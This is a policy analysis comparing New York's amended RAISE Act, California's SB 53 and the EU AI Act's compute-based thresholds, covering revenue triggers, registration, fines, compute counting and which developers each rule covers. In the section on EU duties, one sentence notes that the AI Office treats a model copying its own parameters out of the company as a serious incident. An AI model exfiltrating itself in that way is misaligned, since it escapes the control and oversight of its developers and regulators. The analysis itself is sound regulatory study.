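A New York governor can agree to sign a bill in return for a second bill that changes it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that these changes, called chapter amendments, can range from technical corrections to a serious weakening of what legislators passed. In December 2025, Governor Hochul first proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with California's language, with minimal changes.

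Governor Hochul's official reason was that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes this phrase from the approval message. The objection is to the bill as a whole. The loose definition of compute cost would be a good example of the problem, but so would the ban on releasing a model that creates an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which the amendment also removed.

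The industry's stated reason was uniformity. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy" and giving clearer expectations to companies operating in several states. Leading the Future, a political action committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also attacked the bill as part of a patchwork of state laws.

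The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, wanted to keep the cost trigger. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists it among the major parts of the bill they lost and gives two arguments for it: many AI developers raise millions or billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and Chinese developers generally have lower revenue, so a revenue test lets both groups avoid the heaviest duties. In return for accepting California's text as the base, the sponsors kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, against 15 days in California, and won a new state office to oversee the law.

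Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from large technology companies. Leading the Future was running advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress at the time, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that the group had "scared" Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson replied that campaign donations do not affect government decisions. Lapowsky's sources also said that Tech:NYC, the local industry group, preferred some of the original wording to California's, so the governor's proposal went further than the group had asked.

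Judging from the order of events, the most likely explanation is that the trigger was removed because the text around it was removed, and the sponsors used what bargaining power they had on the reporting deadline and the new office. The evidence above doesn't show that anyone weighed training cost against revenue and chose revenue.

### What New York lost and gained

The most important loss is the stricter requirements for startups that have little revenue but spend heavily on training (the second row of the table). Under the training-cost trigger, a startup that spent $139 million on a training run would have had to write and publish a safety plan and hold back a model that created an unreasonable risk. Now it has to publish a short description of the model and report incidents, and it faces no fines from the attorney general if it fails to.

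The amendments also narrowed the act's coverage in two smaller ways that have attracted less attention. The original act applied to any AI model that passed its thresholds, while the amended one applies only to foundation models, so it no longer covers a very large model built for a single scientific purpose. The original also covered a company that bought all the rights to a frontier model. The amended definition refers only to those who trained the model or began training it, so a company that buys a finished model and never trains one seems to have no duties.

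The amendment made the test much easier to apply, because nobody has to average cloud prices or decide which training run was the final one. A developer that works out its status in California has also worked it out for New York. The amendment widened coverage in one respect, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations now counts regardless of what it cost. As chips get cheaper, this will bring in developers that the original act would not have covered.

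Illinois has since passed a frontier law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) describes the law's requirements as similar to California's, with independent safety audits added. Unless Congress overrides these laws, a large developer will face different deadlines and audit duties from state to state, even though the laws have similar coverage.

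### Registration

Unlike California's law, New York's amended act bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the new oversight office. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, and everyone who did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other important details change.

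The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, runs the system. Hochul announced the plan in September 2026, as *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026) reports, and the portal opened on November 10. Developers have until January 1, 2027, to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

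After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to owe it. The penalty clause also mistakenly refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that file, which will give the public an official record of which companies accept that they meet both the compute threshold and the revenue test. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue do not have to register, so the state will have no equivalent list of them.

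## How does the EU's 10^25 FLOP presumption work?

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on the developer of any model that poses "systemic risk", regardless of the developer's revenue. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. But a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission, which enforces these rules, can classify models that used less compute as posing systemic risk. The California and New York laws have no procedure for either.

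### What the presumption stands in for

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This compares a model with its competitors and doesn't directly measure how dangerous it is. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding account of how it will apply the Act, confirm that the bar will rise as models improve. A new model that only equals the best models of 2024 could therefore fall below the bar in 2026, even though it could help an attacker just as much as they could.

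The Act leaves the Commission to specify the tools for measuring these capabilities. Until it does, providers mostly have to rely on the compute presumption. The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission uses a separate rough test to identify these: a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only forecast the weather is outside the rules, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

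### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

The duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and offers it in the EU under its own name. They apply wherever the provider has its headquarters and whether or not it charges for the model. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models a company never releases publicly.

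A provider has to estimate a model's total training compute before starting the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep counting, because the Commission treats any further training by the same provider as part of the same model's development. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and then spends another 3 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has to notify the Commission even though the model is already in use.

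When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecast results if training is unfinished. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and anything else that affects its capabilities. It accepts this argument only if the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question.

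The Commission doesn't exempt a model because its provider has safeguards, though they count toward compliance. It considers that a highly capable model still poses systemic risks that its provider must keep managing. This seems right, since otherwise a provider could gain an exemption by promising precautions and then have no obligation under Article 55 to keep them in place.

A provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument against the presumption. Before rejecting the argument, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. The Commission describes no procedure for reopening the matter simply because competitors have overtaken the model.

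### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it has to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or indications of it such as cost, training time or energy use
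- the types of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access
- the number of registered end users

The last two criteria let the Commission consider how widely a model has spread, which compute does not measure. Revenue is not a criterion, though a company with 10,000 business customers will usually earn revenue.

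A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and detailed reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model that passed 10^25 FLOP if the provider failed to notify the Commission. In that case the duties date from when the model met the capability test, and the provider may owe a fine.

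One practical weakness of designation is that developers of models below 10^25 FLOP generally don't have to notify anyone, so the Commission has to discover an unusually capable small model for itself, perhaps only after its release. That could be too late for an open-weight model, because people will already have downloaded copies that no regulator can recall.

### The duties that follow

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

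- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses in the EU
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks

Providers have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. The AI Office counts it as a serious incident if someone steals the model's parameters or if the model copies its own parameters out of the company. These duties apply at a tenth of California's compute threshold and go further than California's, because providers have to reduce the risks rather than only follow a framework of their own.

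Passing the threshold also removes an exemption for some open-weight developers. Those who release a smaller model under a free and open-source licence don't need to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies building on it. This exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk.

Providers can most easily demonstrate compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, only formal technical standards would give providers a legal presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

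### What counts toward the total

The presumption depends on "cumulative" compute. As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. The table shows how the Commission treats the main cases.

| Use of computing | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the model's parameters | Yes |
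| Training existing models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger "parent" model used for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning | No |
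| Safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory research, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data | No |

The rule on synthetic data can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Suppose a developer uses a model with 500 billion parameters to generate 20 trillion tokens, then trains a new model on the best 2 trillion. Generating the text takes 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the new model over the threshold before its own training begins. If the developer counted only the tokens it kept, the figure would be 2 × 10^24. On a literal reading of the rule, the developer could avoid counting any of this compute by publishing the data. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That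 justifies excluding text that a developer found online, but not text that it generated itself.

Excluding the parent model's compute leaves the same gap for distilled models that New York created when it dropped its distillation clause. In the EU, however, the Commission can remedy this by designating a distilled model as posing systemic risk under Annex XIII.

Providers can estimate compute with the formula based on parameters and tokens, or from the number, average speed and running time of their chips. For example, 10,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days. The Commission accepts a good-faith estimate with an error of up to 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 could therefore have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

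A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too. For an original trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25. But if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The original developer's secrecy can therefore make the limit six times lower in this example. The Commission expects few modifications to reach these limits for now.

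### No revenue floor

At $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the New York example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. Even a startup with no sales has the full Article 55 duties once its training run passes the threshold. California's law imposes no duties on any developer for a model of that size.

Small developers get some allowances in how they comply, but none of these exempts them from Article 55. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims, call for simpler ways for small firms to meet the rules, and reporting commitments under the Code of Practice are supposed to reflect a company's size. In 2025 the Commission also promised to give particular consideration to companies that had not released a systemic-risk model before, so that they could reach the market on time. This promise helps well-funded newcomers as well as small ones.

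Size also affects fines, though not always in the small developer's favour. Article 101 lets the Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, and this is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

The Act treats smaller companies more leniently under Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots or recruitment tools that may run on a general-purpose model. Small and medium-sized companies, which have fewer than 250 staff and up to €50 million in turnover or €43 million in assets, face whichever maximum is *lower*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, extended the lower maximum for most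 of these fines to "small mid-caps", which can have up to 749 staff and €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets. It didn't change Article 101. The table compares the maximum fines, assuming that the first two companies have few enough staff to qualify for the lower maximum.

| Company's annual turnover | For breaking the rules on general-purpose models | For breaking most rules on AI systems |
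|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €15 million | €300,000 |
| €100 million | €15 million | €3 million (€15 million before the Omnibus) |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | €1.5 billion |

A startup with €10 million in turnover could therefore face a maximum fine 50 times higher for a breach involving its model than for one involving its chatbot. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it probably won't fine a company more than its annual sales. But the formula itself makes no allowance for small model developers, whereas California exempts them from civil penalties.

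The Omnibus also left Articles 51, 52 and 55 and Annex XIII unchanged. The paperwork it simplified for smaller companies covers high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models.

### The dispute over updating the number

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without passing a new law. Article 51 directs it to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when this is necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. The Omnibus kept this arrangement. It gives the Commission more power than California's Department of Technology, which conducts an annual review but can only make recommendations.

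The Act gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold, but they can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to keep covering a given level of ability, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its wording supports raising the threshold as those models grow. Someone who thinks a fixed level of ability is dangerous would have reason to oppose raising it.

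Most of the pressure so far has been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and prominent voice on AI risk, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. Article 52 already allowed rebuttals, and the Commission had explained the procedure in its guidelines less than two weeks earlier. The Commission planned to brief national governments on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

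The review seemed to be moving forward in February 2026, when LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed the compute threshold among the year's priorities, with less priority for work on the criteria for systemic risk. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. The article called the threshold outdated because it reflected 2023 technology, and said that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months.

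The Commission appears not to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by late 2026, so 10^25 FLOP still applies. The Commission gained the power to fine providers on August 2, 2026. Providers that released their models before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### What a presumption does better and worse than a fixed line

An outdated threshold does less harm under the EU's system than under California's. If 10^25 FLOP covers too many models, some developers can rebut the presumption, and if it misses a dangerous model, the Commission can designate that model. Unless the Legislature changes the law, California can't impose duties under SB 53 on the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, whatever the model can do.

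The 10^25 FLOP threshold mainly determines whether the developer or the Commission has to act first. If a model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to produce evidence that it is not among the most advanced, whereas the Commission has to find a model below the threshold and justify including it. Putting the burden on the developer makes sense because it knows far more about its own model. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would be a smaller concession than it sounds, because the Commission could still designate a model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although it would have to find the model first.

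This flexibility makes the law less predictable. A developer can quickly check its planned compute against a fixed threshold, but to predict whether a rebuttal will succeed, it has to forecast the abilities of its own model and its rivals' models, then guess how large a gap the Commission will require. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the guidelines contain helpful indicators but no exhaustive method for identifying systemic risk.

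Rebutting the presumption may also be hardest for the companies with the strongest case. A startup that only just passes 10^25 is likely to be well behind the leaders by now, but it has to pay for the benchmarks and legal work to show this, and for meeting the Article 55 duties while it waits. A large company can afford this but probably has a weaker case, because its models are closer to the frontier. The ladder-pulling criticism therefore partly applies to the EU's rules, even though developers can contest the presumption.

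Deciding cases individually also takes staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that 36 people work in the unit that evaluates models. They also have other work. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that incidents at AI labs had become the first test of the Commission's new powers. If tens of developers notify and many contest the presumption, the unit could spend much of its time on models far below the frontier and have little time to look for capable models below the threshold. A higher threshold would reduce the number of notifications and challenges, but it would also leave more models for the Commission to find on its own.

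## Which developers does each test catch?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, probably fall under all three rules: the EU presumption, the basic state duties and the heavier duties for large developers. Mistral, the leading French developer, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer also called Z.ai, have probably trained models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but no public estimate puts either above the American threshold of 10^26. Outsiders can't tell which rules cover several other well-known developers, because AI companies seldom publish their training compute and private ones seldom publish their revenue.

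### Where the estimates come from

The laws use a developer's own count of its training compute. Outsiders mostly rely on estimates from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can apply the standard formula based on parameters and tokens. Otherwise, its researchers often estimate compute from the model's test scores, using the scores of models whose compute they know. When they tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25.

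Revenue figures have a different problem, which is that news reports usually give annualised revenue, while the state laws use revenue from the previous calendar year. Epoch AI defines annualised revenue as a company's recent revenue, such as last month's, extrapolated over a year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than the calendar-year figure. If a company's sales triple steadily during a year and reach an annualised $800 million in December, it takes in only about $485 million that year and stays out of the large tier.

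Companies also record sales differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that when customers buy access through a cloud platform, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts all of it. If customers spend $700 million on a lab's models this way and the platform keeps 30%, the lab's revenue is $490 million by OpenAI's method and $700 million by Anthropic's. The state laws use gross revenue, but that may not settle which method applies, because the methods differ on whether the lab or the platform is the seller.

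The table's revenue figures for xAI and Zhipu come from other sources. Voronoi, a data graphics site, uses Epoch's estimates to put xAI's annualised revenue at $500 million in 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that Zhipu took in $104.8 million in a year and lost about $680 million.

### The table

The table shows which developers each test covers as written, assuming that each developer offers its models in the EU, California and New York. A developer enters the basic state tier at 10^26 operations, and the large tier if it and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in combined revenue. Google, Meta, Alibaba and SpaceX earn well over $500 million from their other businesses, so their exact revenue doesn't affect the result.

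| Developer | Revenue | Largest compute estimate | EU presumption | Basic state tier | Large state tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | You and Bye, August 2026: over $40 billion annualised | Epoch AI, mid-2025: 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
| Anthropic | You and Bye, July 2026: $65 billion annualised | Epoch AI, mid-2025: 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |
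| Google | Far above $500 million, through its parent Alphabet | Epoch AI, mid-2025: 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra); newer models unknown | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Meta | Far above $500 million | Epoch AI, mid-2025: 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| xAI | Voronoi, 2025: $500 million annualised for xAI alone; SpaceX far above that | Epoch AI: 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
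| Mistral | You and Bye, late 2025 or 2026: under $1 billion annualised | Epoch AI, mid-2025: 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Probably | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Fortune, 2025: $105 million | Epoch AI, mid-2025: 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | Probably | Unknown | No in 2026 |
| DeepSeek | You and Bye, late 2025 or 2026: under $1 billion annualised | Epoch AI: 1.0 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V2, 2024); newer models unknown | Unknown | Not in October 2025; unknown since | Not in October 2025; unknown since |
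| Moonshot | You and Bye, late 2025 or 2026: under $1 billion annualised | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Far above $500 million | Epoch AI: 7.9 × 10^24 (Qwen-2.5 72B, 2024); newer models unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes if any model passes 10^26 |
| Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Reflection AI | Exact figures unknown; You and Bye, late 2025 or 2026: under $1 billion annualised each | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, probably not |

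The estimates for OpenAI, Google and Meta are all below 10^26, but they are for models from 2025 or earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. A tenth of that, averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, would reach 10^26 operations in about 17 days. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times the cost of the $139 million training run in the New York example. Much of this computing serves customers, but both companies have very likely crossed the threshold.

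The evidence that Google and Meta have passed the American compute threshold is weaker. Both are among the five leading developers whose chip use Epoch AI tracks, and in 2025 the preliminary estimate of training compute for Meta's Behemoth was already half the threshold, but neither fact is proof.

The entry for DeepSeek is based on an October 2025 statement by the Carnegie Endowment that California's compute threshold would not capture the company's latest models. There is no comparable statement about the labs in the last row. Former leaders of OpenAI founded Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, and former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI. All three have raised a lot of money and sold little. A lab with $2 billion from investors could pay for about 14 training runs at $139 million each, so these labs may well be able to afford a frontier model, but that doesn't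 show they have trained one.

### How many models are above each threshold

Some reports from spring 2026 put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at 12, and others put it at more than 30. Epoch AI lists 33 models from 12 developers, so the lower number may be a count of developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic trained 19 of the 33. Epoch AI also identified 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

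The list stops in mid-2025. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) presented a count above 30 as recent growth, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that the count had already reached that level in June 2025. The true total must be higher by now. Developers announced about two such models a month in 2024, and at that pace there would be about 70 by the end of 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

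Only two models on the mid-2025 list, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Claude Opus 4's place is doubtful because Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The list predates Grok 4.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, passed the American compute threshold, and GPT-4, from 2023, was within a factor of five of it. Some commentary still says that no model has passed the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, written after Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, makes this mistake and also wrongly places the threshold "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

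The article's estimate that five to eight companies fall under the law, including Microsoft, has a related problem. Revenue alone never brings a company under the law, so if no model had passed 10^26, the law would have covered only companies that had begun a training run above that threshold. Epoch's researchers reviewed Microsoft's releases and included none of them in their list, even at the EU's lower threshold. Microsoft may have trained a larger model since, but the company's size is not evidence that it did.

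The claim about 10^26 was nearly true in early 2025, which may be why it persists. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, wrote that Anthropic told him around then that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

The number of models above 10^26 is likely to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The researchers projected the largest training run in each year from spending on chips, the computing a dollar buys and the length of training runs. They then assumed that other models would trail the largest in training compute roughly as they did from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for how many developers stay near the frontier.

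In the forecast's low scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at about $30 billion, and there are 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the high scenario, one cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030, and there are 80 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 528 by 2030. The forecast includes only publicly known, notable models, and it counts a base model and its later variants, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as one model.

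In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado uses Epoch AI's forecast to argue that a threshold meant for a handful of models will soon cover a couple of hundred. That is right about models, but the duties fall on developers, and a large developer can cover ten frontier models in one safety framework. On the mid-2025 list, developers average nearly three models each above 10^25. At the same ratio, 200 models above 10^26 would come from about 70 developers. This is a crude guess, and Epoch AI leaves the number of developers to future work. But if dozens of companies pass 10^26, many will probably be small, and the revenue test will matter far more than it does now.

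### A lab with a rich owner

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, at a valuation of $250 billion, according to PitchBook (2026). As a subsidiary, xAI has to add SpaceX's revenue to its own, which puts the total far above $500 million.

xAI would have been a close case on its own sales. Its annualised revenue only reached $500 million during 2025, so its AI business probably took in less than that over the calendar year. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, nearly a year's sales at the annualised rate. Without the rule on affiliates, xAI might have owed only the basic duties in 2026, even though it developed the largest training run with a public estimate.

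SpaceX's purchase of the lab may have changed less than it seems, because companies with the same controlling owner are also affiliates. If Elon Musk controlled both companies before the deal, SpaceX's revenue already counted. The timing would matter more if an unrelated company had bought the lab. If a company became an affiliate in February, it is unclear whether its revenue from the previous year would count immediately. If it doesn't, the lab could stay in the basic tier until the following January.

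Fortune names Alibaba among the backers of Moonshot, which was valued at $10 billion in a January 2026 funding round. Alibaba's revenue would count toward Moonshot's total only if Alibaba took control, and Moonshot would then easily exceed the revenue threshold. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer, and if he controls both, the fund's revenue counts toward DeepSeek's total.

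### A year of rapid growth

Anthropic's history shows how much the previous-year rule can matter. Its annualised revenue grew from $87 million in early 2024 to about $1 billion at the end of that year. If it grew at a steady rate, Anthropic took in roughly $370 million during 2024. If SB 53 had taken effect in January 2025 instead of January 2026, Anthropic would probably have been in the basic tier for all of 2025, even though its annualised revenue rose to $9 billion that year. It could then have released Claude Opus 4, which may have been its first model above 10^26, without publishing a risk assessment under the law.

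The delay did not help Anthropic, because its 2025 revenue put it in the large tier from the day SB 53 took effect. Another company that grows as fast could benefit from the delay.

### Revenue from other businesses

A company with large sales of any kind enters the large tier as soon as it begins training a frontier model. The Saudi oil company Aramco is on the mid-2025 list with a model that Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 operations to train. That estimate is so close to the EU threshold that only Aramco's own count of its training compute could settle whether the presumption applies. If Aramco began a training run of 10^26 operations, it would immediately become a large developer in California and New York, before the model had earned anything.

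The same is true of Nvidia, Huawei and ByteDance, which each have one model on the list, with estimates between 1.1 and 2.5 × 10^25. All of these estimates are well below the American threshold.

### Reaching developers abroad

A developer can meet a law's thresholds and still be outside the state's reach. SB 53 isn't limited to companies based in California. According to an analysis on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the state will probably apply it to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

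These conditions are easy to apply to a company that sells a chatbot to New Yorkers, but harder to apply to the developer of an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, so its developer may have no customers in the state. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that six of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, came from Chinese companies. Airbnb has used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

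The duties would not normally pass to the American user. Airbnb did not become a frontier developer by using Qwen, since it trained nothing. Cursor's position is less clear because it trained Kimi further. California counts the compute used in the original training run and in later changes, so Cursor might count as the developer of a frontier model if Kimi had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. No public estimate of Kimi's training compute is that high.

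If a Chinese developer did pass 10^26 operations, a US state's power over it would depend on the developer's business and assets in the United States. Alibaba does business there, so a state could probably serve it with a lawsuit and collect a fine. A developer with no American office, customers or assets could ignore a judgment with little consequence. The EU has the same difficulty with providers that publish a model but have no presence in Europe.

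### Where the tests disagree

The table groups developers by which tests treat them differently. For the EU, "full duties" means the duties for models with systemic risk, which apply unless the provider successfully contests the presumption.

| Compute and revenue | Known or possible examples | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10^25 and 10^26, revenue over $500 million | Nvidia, Huawei, ByteDance and perhaps Aramco, on 2025 estimates | Full duties | No duties |
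| Between 10^25 and 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | Zhipu and perhaps Mistral, on the latest estimates | Full duties | No duties |
| Over 10^26, revenue of $500 million or less | No confirmed example; possibly a well-funded new lab | Full duties | Basic duties |
| Below 10^25, any revenue | Perhaps DeepSeek and Moonshot | No systemic-risk duties unless the Commission designates the model | No duties |

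In late 2026, the EU and state rules cover different developers mostly because their compute thresholds differ tenfold. On these estimates, Zhipu and Nvidia both fall under the EU's rules but not the states', despite having very different revenues. The revenue test has made little observable difference so far, because xAI and Anthropic, the only developers with public compute estimates above 10^26, both now have revenues far over $500 million.

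The public might not find out if a low-revenue lab has trained a frontier model. New York's register will not list the lab, and in California a lab that does not release its model has no release report to publish. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines or Reflection AI could already be in the basic tier, then, without appearing on any public list.

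## How well does training compute track danger?

Training compute predicts fairly well which developers will first build a model with a new dangerous ability, but not who else will have that ability a year later. In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the largest users of compute, released models with exceptionally large jumps in hacking ability. But smaller companies have typically matched the leaders' hacking ability within four to ten months, with models that anyone can download. Some of those models may fall below the thresholds.

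### From compute to ability to harm

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's training compute to its error in predicting unseen text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant share of the avoidable error. If that share were 20%, a model with 100 units of avoidable error at 10^24 FLOP would have 80 at 10^25 and 64 at 10^26. The pattern depends on a sensible balance between model size and training data, so it could weaken if good data runs out. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion.

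Models usually become more capable as they make fewer errors, but not at a steady rate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored almost nothing on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a nearly correct sum counts as wrong. They may be right, but the jumps still matter to regulators because many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer with attack software, are also all-or-nothing.

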